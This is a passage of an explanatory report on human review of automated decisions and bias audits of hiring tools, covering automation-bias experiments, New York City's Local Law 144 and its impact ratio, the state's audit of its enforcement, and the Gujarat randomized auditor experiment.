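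Psychologists had by then studied automation bias for more than two decades, often in aviation. They distinguish errors of omission, when someone fails to act because the system gave no alert, from errors of commission, when someone follows wrong advice despite evidence against it. Experts make both. For *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of which were deliberately wrong. The least experienced readers rated about 80 percent of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20 percent when it was wrong. Very experienced readers also rated about 80 percent correctly when the suggestion was right, but less than half when it was wrong.

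Green cites a study in which London police using live facial recognition judged its matches to be correct three times as often as they were. He also found that automation bias persisted after people were trained and explicitly told to check the system. Telling reviewers about the bias, as Article 14 in effect requires, is therefore unlikely to remove it.

Explaining the output doesn't reliably help either. The EDPS describes a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for imaginary patients. They chose worse treatments when a wrong recommendation came with a limited but easily understood explanation, so a simple explanation can make bad advice more convincing. Asking people for their own answer before they see the machine's, which researchers call cognitive forcing, has had better results in experiments. It also takes longer, because the reviewer has to do the work the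 software was meant to save.

Two 2025 studies of discrimination bear closely on Nadia's case. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Kyra Wilson and colleagues tested how simulated AI recommendations affected 528 people's choices between job candidates. Without recommendations, or with racially neutral ones, participants chose candidates of different races at equal rates. When the recommendations favoured one group, participants also favoured that group in up to 90 percent of cases. The recommendations therefore appear to have created a racial preference that participants had not shown on their own.

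In a larger study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, professional experience did not provide the check that the law expects from a reviewer. The study had 1,400 professionals make human resources and lending decisions, some with AI recommendations and others without. One version of the AI system was designed to reduce bias, and the other was not. The EDPS reports that the professionals were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones. They also tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness, whether or not anyone had stated those interests.

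### Overriding the wrong cases

Reviewers who do disagree with a system can make its decisions worse. Courts in several parts of the United States gave judges risk scores to help them decide whom to release before trial. Judges often overrode the recommendations, but mostly to keep people in jail. Several studies that Green reviews also found that judges treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score.

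Daniela Sele and Marina Chugunova's *Putting a Human in the Loop*, on Oxford Law Blogs, summarises an experiment at ETH Zurich that shows how this can happen even without prejudice. In 2021, the two researchers asked 292 students to predict how other people had done in a maths test. The students saw a short profile of each person and could take advice from either a statistical model or other humans. The researchers matched the two sources so that their advice was almost identical, and told the students that both were equally accurate on average.

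When students had to accept the advice unchanged, they chose the model 66 percent of the time. Letting them adjust the advice raised this by 7 percentage points and made them more confident in their predictions, but their adjustments made the predictions less accurate. Students were less likely to change advice with a large error than advice with a small one, and when they did correct a large error, they tended to correct it by less.

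The participants were students guessing test results, with no expertise and little at stake, but the pattern is fairly general. In *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024), Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone, a difference usually considered small. The losses were concentrated in decision tasks, while tasks that involved creating content tended to show gains. The combination usually did better than either alone when people were better than the AI, but adding a person usually made the result worse when the AI was better.

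As a tool improves, its reviewer has to become much more selective, or she will add more errors than she corrects. Suppose a tool makes 1,000 decisions and gets 100 wrong. A reviewer reverses 40 percent of the wrong decisions, but also 5 percent of the right ones. She corrects 40 errors and adds 45, which leaves 105. Now suppose the tool improves and gets only 20 wrong, while the reviewer's rates stay the same. She corrects 8 errors and adds 49, which leaves 61, about three times as many as the tool makes alone. The AI systems in Vaccaro's experiments are now old, and if the pattern holds, a reviewer with nothing to add does more harm with today's systems.

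The affected person has reason to care about which way a reviewer errs, as well as how often. If a recruiter reads only the applications that the tool rejected, and can only put people back on the shortlist, she can't mistakenly reject anyone the tool accepted. Her mistakes may waste the employer's time, and each extra name on the shortlist slightly reduces the others' chances. A similar rule for bail would let judges release people whom the tool would detain, but not detain people whom it would release. This would have prevented many of the harmful overrides by US judges, though perhaps it would have made the public somewhat less safe. Most laws on human oversight don't distinguish between overrides that help the affected person and overrides that hurt her.

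### What the reviewer can see

The most encouraging evidence comes from a hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff take calls about suspected child abuse and neglect and decide which families to investigate. Since 2016 the Allegheny Family Screening Tool has given them a score that predicts how likely a child is to be removed from home within two years. For a time the tool miscalculated some of the scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores staff had seen with the correct ones and found that staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it.

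Nobody had told the Allegheny County staff about the fault. But they had heard the caller's account of what was going on in the family, while the tool calculated its score from administrative records, so they had reason to doubt a score that didn't fit the call. The Zurich students saw only a short profile and could hardly know when the model had missed something. The Allegheny staff may also have reduced unfairness. Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, estimated that the tool alone would have produced a gap of 20 percent between the rates at which Black and white children were referred for investigation, compared with 9 percent in the staff's actual decisions.

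This evidence comes from one county, and the corrected score is only a prediction, so staff who disagreed with a wrong score were not necessarily right about the family. But *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang, 2023), a study of bail decisions, supports the same explanation. It found that 90 percent of the judges studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. The other 10 percent did better. They appeared to make more use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked, and they were less likely to overreact to striking events. Having extra information is not enough, since most judges had access to it and used it badly.

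Discrimination is particularly hard for a reviewer to see because it rarely shows in a single file. This may explain why professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment did not favour the fair system.

Nadia's recruiter would have an advantage over the tool if he knew why she had stopped working. He gets no advantage from rereading documents the software has already processed, but he might get one by phoning her or by knowing that the warehouse manager would not mind an employment gap. An employer that wants human review to protect applicants should therefore ask what information the reviewer will have that the software doesn't.

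### Green's proposal and a reply to it

Green thinks human review that works badly is worse than useless, because it makes a doubtful system look safe. He points to *State v. Loomis* (2016), in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores when sentencing, provided they used their own discretion. The court upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green objects that the score has no purpose if it never changes a sentence, and needs a better safeguard than the judge's discretion if it does. He argues that if the court did not trust the tool, it should have kept it out of sentencing.

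He would instead require government agencies to justify an algorithm before adopting it, starting with a written explanation of why it is suitable. He would rule out some uses, such as facial recognition by the police, however accurate the software became. For other uses, how much people should be involved depends on how much discretion the decision needs and how far rigorous tests support the algorithm. People should decide alone when the decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is unreliable. When the decision needs little discretion and the algorithm is reliable, the algorithm can take the main role, and too much human involvement could make decisions worse. In mixed cases people should normally decide, unless research shows that the algorithm helps them.

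An agency that plans to rely on human reviewers would also need evidence that they can do the job. Green suggests starting with cheap laboratory experiments on members of the public, then testing the staff who would use the system, and monitoring them once it is in use. The starting assumption would be that human oversight does not work. The agency would then publish its justification, and could not use the algorithm until the public or an elected body approved it. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already had a similar procedure for surveillance technology, under which city departments must get the council's consent.

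The proposal puts the burden of proof on the people who choose the system, who have far more control over it than a caseworker does. But it depends on experiments that realistically reproduce the work. A laboratory version of the Allegheny hotline might give members of the public a short written summary and a score. They would probably override the score badly, as the Zurich students did, and the county might conclude that human review was useless there, even though the test had left out the phone call that made review work. Green could reply that a good experiment would include a recording of the call, and that he wants to test real staff as well. That is fair, but such experiments would take longer and cost more, and meanwhile the agency would continue with its old process, which may be worse. An elected council may also fail to protect people whom voters dislike, such as those suspected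 of benefit fraud.

Johann Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence*, responds differently to the same evidence. He also wants organisations to justify their systems and publish test results, but he would design the process on the assumption that reviewers will sometimes be biased, careless or too close to the organisation. To keep the whole arrangement from failing when a reviewer does, several people would share decisions, overseers would serve limited terms with narrow mandates, and affected people could go to court.

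This seems more realistic than expecting an agency to prove in advance that its reviewers are reliable, though Laux says it would not guarantee AI systems free of risk. It works less well if everyone involved has the same bias. Two recruiters who both put the company's interests first, like many of the professionals in the Joint Research Centre's study, will probably agree on the wrong answer. Neither proposal would help Nadia much in the short term. Green's covers government agencies, and her employer would adopt Laux's only if the law required it or the employer saw some advantage.

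### What regulators count as meaningful review

European data protection authorities said in 2018 that human involvement must be more than a token gesture. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data. A recruiter who routinely clicks "confirm" would not meet this standard, but the authorities said little about how to recognise a good reviewer.

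The EDPS now calls oversight meaningful when it improves the quality of decisions, which is a much harder test than having a person present. It takes over four conditions from work by Sarah Sterz and colleagues (2024):

- The system lets the reviewer intervene.
- The reviewer has the information needed to assess the output.
- The reviewer is free to override it.
- The reviewer intends to do the job properly, for instance by trying to make decisions fair.

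The last condition depends partly on the employer, since a reviewer with a daily quota has a reason not to look closely. Where staff rely heavily on recommendations, the EDPS wants deployers to presume that the system decides alone. That resembles the CJEU's reasoning in OQ's case, although the EDPS says it is not giving a legal interpretation.

The Dutch Data Protection Authority asks more practical questions in its March 2025 draft, such as how long reviewers have for each case, whether they can get information that the algorithm lacks, and what happens to them when they override it. The draft covers people, technology, process and governance, and the final version of July 2025 kept this structure (Digital Policy Alert, *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*, 2025). The Authority says the draft is not a checklist, and some organisations that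 commented on it asked what legal status the final guidance would have (PPC Land, *Dutch regulator publishes responses on human oversight in AI decision making*).

The draft also suggests ways to test whether review works. The simplest is to count how often reviewers reject the output, but this number is easy to misread. According to the EDPS, an external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95 percent of cases. If the system was right 95 percent of the time, the officers could have shown excellent judgement, or they could have accepted nearly everything and rejected a few cases at random. A target for overrides would make things worse, because reviewers could meet it by reversing good decisions.

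An organisation gets better evidence by testing reviewers' attention and judgement directly. It can plant wrong outputs in their work and see whether they notice, as airports do when they project images of fictional weapons onto X-ray screens. It can also have reviewers decide some cases without the algorithm and compare the results, or add randomly chosen people to the list of those the algorithm flagged, so that reviewers can't assume everyone on it is suspicious. But reviewers who feel watched may become less willing to challenge the system, as happened in Poland, so the organisation has to make clear that it is testing the process and won't punish honest mistakes.

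Few organisations seem to have such evidence. In August 2025 the Dutch authority wrote to the country's tax administration about more than 100 tools that it used to select tax returns and other cases for extra attention. The authority's *Toelichting op het verzoek om een plan te maken* (2025) says that the administration reported human intervention for more than three quarters of the tools and none for nearly 15 percent. For a few, it was unknown whether a person intervened. The authority did not accept the reported intervention as sufficient and told the administration to assess whether it was meaningful. The administration had carried out a data protection impact assessment, a formal study of risks to the people affected, for fewer than one tool in ten.

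## What does an auditor check, and what can an audit show?

A recruiter who reads one application at a time can rarely tell whether a scoring tool marks down women or people who have been ill. An auditor can look for such a pattern across thousands of scores. New York City has required bias audits of hiring tools since July 2023, but the requirement has achieved little so far, largely because employers can decide for themselves whether it applies to them.

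### The steps of an audit

Suppose Nadia's employer asks an auditor to examine the tool that gave her 41 points. They first have to decide whether the audit will cover only the developer's model or the employer's whole hiring process, including the rule that recruiters open only applications with more than 60 points. That rule is why nobody opened Nadia's file, and an audit of the model alone would miss it. They must also decide what kind of fault to look for. *Addressing the regulatory gap* lists audits of robustness, security, privacy and interpretability alongside audits of bias, and a tool that passes one of these can fail another.

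The auditor then needs criteria, and reasonable criteria can conflict. Suppose 50 of 100 male applicants and 30 of 100 female applicants could do the job well. A tool that picked exactly those 80 people would make no mistakes, but it would select women at 60 percent of the rate for men. It would pass an audit that compared error rates and probably fail one that compared selection rates. Reid Blackman, who runs the ethics consultancy Virtue, argues in *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022) that choosing between such measures is an ethical decision that no software package can make.

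For that study, Sasha Costanza-Chock, Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini interviewed prominent people in the field and surveyed 152 others, 56 of whom had taken part in an audit. Only 7 percent of the auditors used a standardised framework and set of tools. Two auditors could therefore examine Nadia's tool, each follow their own method correctly and reach opposite conclusions.

An auditor with access to the system can gather evidence in two main ways. Records of real applicants show how the tool treated them, but the men and women may differ in experience as well as sex. Paired CVs avoid this problem, but the auditor must first think of testing for career gaps. Just over three quarters of the auditors in the survey checked the tool's accuracy and fairness on sample data, and the same share checked the quality of its training data. Only about half checked whether people could report harm or appeal,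 so the other half could approve a tool without learning whether someone like Nadia could challenge her score.

A careful auditor might conclude only that version 2.1 of the tool selected women at 90 percent of the rate for men among 4,000 people who applied to this employer last year. That wouldn't show that the tool is fair, or that next year's version will give the same result. Readers often can't check even such a narrow conclusion, because auditors seldom publish their work. When Costanza-Chock and colleagues asked 43 auditors for links to their methods, seven linked to some documentation and four to results. Several said that confidentiality agreements with clients prevented them from sharing more.

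Fixing an automated decision system depends on someone with power over it. The press reported in 2018 that Amazon had abandoned a hiring algorithm after its own staff found that it discriminated against women. An outside auditor can recommend abandoning a system but usually cannot require it.

### Three kinds of access

An auditor's findings depend heavily on what the developer and deployer are willing to show. An auditor with black-box access sees only a system's inputs and outputs, but that can be enough to expose a serious problem. The news organisation ProPublica analysed COMPAS risk scores and found that they wrongly marked Black defendants as likely to reoffend more often than they did white defendants. The journalists needed defendants' scores and later criminal records, but not the scoring formula.

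An auditor can find a gap in a tool's outputs much more easily than its cause. If Nadia's tool gives lower scores to women, the reason might be career gaps, part-time work or the wording of their CVs. An auditor can test each guess with invented applications, but may never think of the right one. Outsiders who collect outputs without permission also take a legal risk. One journalist told the researchers that the biggest barrier was probably the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, an anti-hacking law that companies can use against people who break a website's terms of service. A federal court had ruled that research into algorithmic discrimination did not violate the act, but the journalist still worried about it.

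Access to internals means seeing the code, the model's weights or its training data. Christo Wilson and colleagues had this kind of access when they audited pymetrics, a company that screened job candidates. They examined its code and tested how the system performed on deliberately biased data, which an outsider could not have fed into it. If Nadia's tool is a simple points formula, an auditor with the code can see how many points it deducts for a two-year gap. A modern language model has billions of weights, and an auditor can't learn from reading them why one CV received 41 points. The auditor can still retrain or alter the model and measure what changes. But the code may not record the employer's decision to ignore everyone who scored below 60.

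The auditor can learn about that decision from documents and staff. The consultancy ORCAA audited HireVue, another candidate-screening company, by assessing its documentation and interviewing people inside and outside the firm. Staff may know about earlier complaints, or admit that nobody checked whether career gaps predict poor work. They can also be mistaken or defensive, and documents go out of date. Interviews can't establish that a tool scores men and women equally, since staff may never have measured it. Critics later accused HireVue of misrepresenting ORCAA's results and of letting people read the report only under a nondisclosure agreement.

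In Nadia's case, paired CVs could show that a gap lowers the score, the code could show by how much, and a recruiter could reveal the cut-off. Auditors often have less access than this. In the survey, 58 percent of hired contractors and half of independent outsiders lacked the necessary data or technical access, but no auditor who worked inside the audited company did. Each group had only 11 to 16 people, so the exact percentages mean little, though the difference is what one would expect.

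### Local Law 144 and the impact ratio

New York City's Local Law 144 bars employers from using certain automated tools for hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year. Employers must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates that they use the tool. The notice must explain how to request an alternative selection process or an accommodation, but employers don't have to offer an alternative process unless another law requires it. The auditor can't have helped develop, distribute or use the tool, and can't have a financial interest in the employer or the developer, according to Mondaq's *Navigating New York City's Law On Use Of AI In Hiring*. Auditors don't need the city's approval, and the employer can choose and pay its own.

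The central measure is the impact ratio, which compares how often the tool selects people from different groups:

- selection rate = people selected from a group ÷ people assessed in that group
- impact ratio = the group's selection rate ÷ the highest selection rate of any group

Suppose a tool selects 40 of 200 women and 75 of 250 men. The selection rates are 20 percent and 30 percent, so the impact ratio for women is 0.20 ÷ 0.30, or 0.67. The auditor repeats the calculation for racial and ethnic groups and for combinations of sex and race, such as Hispanic women.

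US employment lawyers usually compare this number with 0.8. Under the four-fifths rule, a convention from federal anti-discrimination guidelines, a ratio below 0.8 suggests disparate impact, meaning that a practice disadvantages a protected group whether or not anyone intended it. The tool in the example falls below 0.8, which it would have reached by selecting 48 women instead of 40. A low ratio doesn't prove illegal discrimination, because the employer may be able to show that the test is relevant to the job, and an employer with a ratio above 0.8 can still lose in court.

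Local Law 144 requires auditors to calculate the ratio but doesn't set a pass mark. An employer whose tool has a ratio of 0.3 can publish that result and continue using the tool without breaking this law. The employer might still be breaking other discrimination laws, and would have published evidence that someone could use to sue.

### What the ratio leaves out

#### Scores and cut-offs

Many tools only score applicants, and the employer decides how to use the scores. The city replaces the selection rate for these tools with a scoring rate, which is the share of a group that scores above the median for everyone assessed. The scoring rate can hide a large gap between groups when the employer's cut-off is higher than the median. Suppose 100 women and 100 men apply, the median score is 50, and recruiters open only applications that score above 60, as they do at Nadia's employer.

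| Score | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Below 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 51 to 60 | 40 | 10 |
| Above 60 | 10 | 40 |

Half of the women and half of the men score above the median, so the official impact ratio is 1.0. But recruiters open 10 women's applications and 40 men's, which gives a ratio of 0.25. An auditor who knew the cut-off could find this disparity in minutes. The city also lets employers pool their data if they use the same developer's model, and each may have a different cut-off.

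#### Small groups and missing data

If a tool selects two of ten women and three of ten men, the ratio is again 0.67, but one more woman would raise it to 1.0. With numbers this small, the ratio is almost no evidence about the tool. In the earlier example, with 450 applicants, chance alone would produce a gap that wide only about 2 percent of the time. With very large numbers, a tool can pass the four-fifths test even when chance is a very unlikely explanation for the gap. A tool that selects 2,700 of 10,000 women and 3,000 of 10,000 men has a ratio of 0.9, but it selects 300 fewer women than men.

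The city lets auditors leave out any group that makes up less than 2 percent of the data. This is statistically sensible, but it excludes some of the people most exposed to discrimination. Lucas Wright and colleagues examined published audits for *Null Compliance* (2024) and found that employers had omitted 20 percent of the impact ratios under this rule, mostly those for indigenous groups.

The calculation also leaves out applicants who don't state their sex or race. Suppose another 50 women had applied in the first example without stating their sex, and the tool had rejected them all. The true selection rate for women would be 40 out of 250, or 16 percent, and the true ratio would be 0.53, but the reported ratio would still be 0.67.

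#### People outside the comparison

The required audit covers only sex, race and ethnicity. Federal law also protects people with disabilities and workers aged 40 or over. Legal 500's *State And Local Laws Protecting Workers In The Age Of AI* (2026) warns that software can use continuous employment or graduation year as a stand-in for protected characteristics. An audit that met the city's requirements could therefore miss the penalty for Nadia's illness. Even a willing auditor would find it hard to test for such a penalty, since few applicants tell an employer about an illness.

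Audits also leave out people who never applied. The law covers tools that screen candidates for a specific job, but not tools that search a bank of CVs and decide whom to invite to apply. A tool that invited very few older women could fall outside the law, and a second tool that screened the resulting applicants might still have an excellent ratio.

The ratio also does not measure how well a tool chooses people. Software that picked names at random would tend to score close to 1.0 if enough people applied. That would be fair between groups in one sense, but it would not help a well-qualified applicant whom the software rejected.

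### Few published audits

Wright and colleagues tested the law from a job seeker's position. In October and November 2023, a few months after it took effect, they had 155 Cornell University students search the websites and job listings of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The students and researchers found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 had posted an audit.

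An employer needs an audit only if it relies solely on the tool's output, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. The study therefore doesn't show that about 95 percent of employers broke the law. A company that gives the tool's score 40 percent of the weight and two other criteria 30 percent each needs an audit, but a company that uses the same tool and gives the score 30 percent and the interview 40 percent doesn't. A missing report might mean that the employer has no such tool, has decided that its tool falls outside the law, or is hiding a bad result. Outsiders can't see the weights, so they can't tell whether the employer has complied, a situation the researchers call null compliance.

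They also surveyed the employers, and 23 of the 26 that completed the survey said the law did not apply to them. Some may well have been right. Students who didn't submit applications also could not have seen notices that employers sent only to applicants. The sample consisted mainly of companies that hire Cornell graduates, so it may not represent employers that recruit warehouse staff.

The impact ratios in the published reports are also suspiciously high. Only nine of 386 were below 0.8. *Null Compliance* reports some of the interviews that Lara Groves and colleagues held with people in the audit industry for a companion study, *Auditing Work* (2024). In them, auditors said that many, if not most, of the tools on the market fall below 0.8. Several also had clients who paid for an audit of a tool that the law covered and then declined to publish the audit.

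Both sets of findings could be true. Suppose 100 employers commission audits and half get a ratio below 0.8. If 40 employers with good results publish them but only two with bad results do, the public sees 42 reports, of which 95 percent look good. The auditors were speaking from experience, not from a measurement of the whole market, and they may remember the worst clients best. Still, their accounts of unpublished reports are direct evidence that the public ones are a selected sample. The researchers also knew of one employer that, before their study began, had removed a report with two ratios below 0.8, though it may have done so because it stopped using the tool.

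A company with a bad audit report has a financial incentive to withhold it. The maximum fine under New York City's Local Law 144 is $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation. A discrimination lawsuit could cost far more, and a published impact ratio would help the plaintiff. The company's lawyer might reasonably advise it to risk the fine, particularly if the city seems unlikely to impose one.

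Even employers that published reports gave applicants little help. Trained students often failed to find a report within half an hour, after clicking through 19 pages on average, and the reports they did find gave no explanation that would help someone decide whether to apply. A candidate would also need to know how the employer's human recruiters treat people like her, and the law doesn't require anyone to measure that.

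The law had some effect. One company told the researchers that it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York City, though it still used them elsewhere. Wright and colleagues thought the law was most likely to do good in this way, by making employers ask whether they needed the software. Nobody knows whether that company's applicants are better off.

### The state audits the city

New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces Local Law 144. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the department's enforcement between July 2023 and June 2025. The Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

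The department had relied mainly on complaints and received very few, as Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) notes. The Comptroller's staff tried to find out why by calling 311, the city's general hotline, and posing as people with complaints about hiring tools. Three quarters of the calls never reached the department. According to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, one caller was told to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law. If most calls from applicants also failed to reach the department, the small number of complaints doesn't show that applicants had little to complain about.

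The Comptroller's staff also rechecked 32 companies with published bias audits that the department had already reviewed. They found at least 17 potential problems in material where the department had found one. These concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and the way companies had posted the results. They were not proven violations, and stricter reviewers tend to find more. But the department had not used its own formal workbook for such reviews or consulted the city's technology office, which was available to help. Because all 32 companies had published audits, neither review covered employers that had published nothing.

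*Null Compliance* had described the city as lacking the power to investigate on its own initiative. The Comptroller disagreed, and Timko and Schmidt report that the law allows such investigations but that the department rarely conducted any. The department responded that there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it had relied on complaints because its resources were limited. It accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions for complainants, better records, regular advice from the technology office, and interviews and demonstrations of the tools.

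The department declined to research why so few people complain or to set up a process for finding violations without complaints. It also declined to fully investigate the potential problems the Comptroller had identified, though it might look at some of them. These refusals matter more than the promises because an employer that publishes nothing and attracts no complaint would have almost as little to fear as before, and the department's claim about widespread non-compliance would remain untested.

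The department has since become much more active, though mostly on other subjects. Its new commissioner, Sam Levine, formerly led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. In September 2026 he announced a research division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists, and the mayor plans to add 71 positions to a staff of about 450, according to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This In New York City* (2026). That month the department also reached a $131.5 million settlement with the delivery company DoorDash over workers' pay.

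Legal 500's *New York City Broadens Its Consumer Protection And Antitrust Enforcement Agenda* (2026) reports that on 1 October the department and two other city agencies declared that companies can't blame an algorithm to escape responsibility for breaking the law. WilmerHale mentions Local Law 144 among the laws employers should prepare for. But the department does not appear to have announced a fine or lawsuit under that law by the end of November 2026. New York City Council's *Local Law 25* (2026) orders a study of how automated employment tools affect employees.

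### When nobody has to act on the findings

New York's law requires audits and notices to the people affected, the two measures that respondents to the 2022 survey ranked highest. But it doesn't meet the needs that auditors most often reported. Of the 43 who answered a question about unmet needs, 28 said they had no commitment from the audited organisation to fix problems within a set time, and 23 said they could not require changes before a system went into use. Eighty percent had recommended changes that the organisation did not make.

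Some of that advice may have been bad or too expensive, and auditors tend to favour more power for themselves. The survey was also small and mostly American, and the field has changed since 2022. But recommendations that no one enforces are still a problem. Several people interviewed also explained why companies resist being audited at all. Liz O'Sullivan, then head of the audit firm Parity, said that company lawyers tend to think not knowing that a model discriminates gives some legal protection. An auditor at a social media company said that firms avoid looking for problems because they would then have to fix what they found.

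Auditors also lacked information about what happened to people afterwards. Eighteen of the 43 could not get reports of harm from systems already in use, and 15 could not reach people who had dealt with the system or would in future. Auditors who could reach these people may not have tried very hard to involve them. Forty-one percent of auditors said it was critical to involve those most at risk, but only two provided documents showing they had, though confidentiality may explain some of the difference. An auditor who had spoken to a few rejected applicants might have learned about career gaps without guessing.

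Whether an employer repairs a tool with a bad ratio therefore depends mostly on other laws. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to disparate-impact cases, so employers now have less reason to fear a federal investigation. In December 2025, by contrast, New York State wrote disparate impact expressly into its human rights law, according to National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use*. State courts had already accepted such claims, but the change could encourage more of them. That gives employers more reason to fix a biased tool, but also to hide a bad audit.

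Other states have not copied the city's audit requirement. Since January 2026, it has been a civil rights violation in Illinois for an employer to use AI that has a discriminatory effect in covered employment decisions, whether or not anyone has audited it. Connecticut's new law, whose rules on hiring tools take effect in October 2027, requires detailed notices but no bias audit. Connecticut courts may consider an employer's anti-bias testing when they judge a discrimination claim, which gives employers a reason to test their software and act on the results. But employers can do the testing themselves, choose their own measure and keep the results private unless someone sues.

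## Does it matter who picks and pays the auditor?

New York City lets employers choose and pay the people who audit their hiring tools. An auditor who reports a bad result may lose the client, and one known for being strict may not win new ones.

Suppose an auditor charges Nadia's employer $30,000 a year and expects to keep the contract for five years. If an honest report would end the contract, the auditor would lose $150,000 by writing one. If a flattering report has a 2 percent chance of exposure, and exposure would cost the auditor $2 million in other business, the expected loss from flattery is $40,000. If somebody rechecked one audit in five and always caught a false one, that expected loss would rise to $400,000, and the auditor would be better off financially writing an honest report. These figures are invented, and real auditors also care about doing the job properly. But an auditor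 can often please a client without lying, by choosing the more lenient of two defensible methods.

Credit rating agencies, which grade debt by how likely the borrower is to repay it, are the best-known example. Before the financial crisis of 2008, banks that turned mortgages into securities chose the agency and paid for the rating. The agencies later had to downgrade many securities they had given top grades. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites two studies of the problem. Griffin and Tang found that one agency's internal surveillance team judged complex debt securities more accurately than the team that dealt with the business side. Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by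 the companies seemed to have more business at stake.

Neither study could change who paid and watch what happened. An experiment with pollution auditors in India did.

### The Gujarat experiment

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, began requiring highly polluting plants to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor had to visit three times, measure pollutants in the plant's waste water and chimney gases, and report to the state's pollution regulator. Auditors who filed false reports could lose their certification, and none could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit. Researchers estimated that a proper one cost about 40,000 rupees at a textile plant, the most common type, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

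Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment that covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They put 233 plants, chosen at random, under a new system with four changes:

- The researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each plant, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
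- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the repeat checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

The other 240 plants kept choosing and paying their own auditors. Late in the second year, the colleges repeated readings at a sample of these plants too. Auditors had reported that 93 percent of the plants met the legal limit for particles in chimney gas, but 59 percent of the repeat readings exceeded it. Auditors had also reported 73 percent of plants as just under the limit, while the colleges found only 19 percent there. Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29 percent of readings as within the limit.

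The new system cut such false reports by about 80 percent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported higher pollution at the plants where the client had not chosen them. Better firms joining the scheme therefore can't fully explain the improvement.

About six months after the last audits, pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower on average at plants under the new system than at those in the comparison group. This estimate depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the comparison group, and it shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the researchers capped the most extreme readings. The reductions were mainly in water pollution at the worst plants. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than 3 percentage points, which could be due to chance.

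Only the worst plants cleaned up, probably because of how the regulator enforced the limit. When its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off the plant's utilities in over 70 percent of cases. It did so in fewer than 10 percent of cases when pollution was above the limit but less than one and a half times it, so a plant slightly above the limit had little to fear from an honest auditor.

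Every plant in the new system got all the changes at once, so the experiment can't show which one mattered most. Reported pollution jumped when the bonus for accuracy began, which suggests that the bonus had an effect of its own. The reform also did little about plants that avoided audits altogether. Under both the old and new systems, roughly three in ten plants filed no audit report in a given year.

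### Could the reform work for software?

Gujarat's auditors misreported numbers that someone else could remeasure. New York's impact ratio can also be checked, because a second auditor with the same data and instructions should get the same result. The State Comptroller's staff found many potential problems by rechecking audits that the city had already reviewed. A city that wanted to copy the Gujarat reform could start by having audits rechecked.

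Many other questions about a hiring tool have no agreed answer to check against, such as whether it is fair to mark down applicants for a career gap. If the regulator paid auditors for agreeing with each other, they would learn to predict each other's opinions, and one who noticed something unusual would lose money by reporting it.

Planted faults could partly solve this. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal by Rahman (2012) in which an employer secretly changes something and sees whether the person monitoring it notices. A regulator could alter a copy of a hiring tool to deduct ten points for a career gap, give the copy to auditors, and see who found the deduction. This would catch lazy auditors and those who approve everything. It would not settle whether the deduction was fair, and would test only for faults the regulator had thought of.

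### The yearly audits of large platforms

The biggest trial of paid audits in this field is under way in the European Union. The Digital Services Act, a law on online services, puts extra duties on platforms and search engines that reach at least 45 million people a month in the EU, about a tenth of its population. The European Commission decides which services these are, and it added ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox in August 2026 (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). Such services use software to rank posts and to help decide which ones to remove, so automated decisions can affect their users much as they affect Nadia.

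Article 37, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, requires platforms to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The auditor checks whether the platform meets its duties under the act, which range from fairly specific ones, such as telling people about moderation decisions, to very broad ones, such as assessing and reducing "systemic risks" to fundamental rights, public health or elections.

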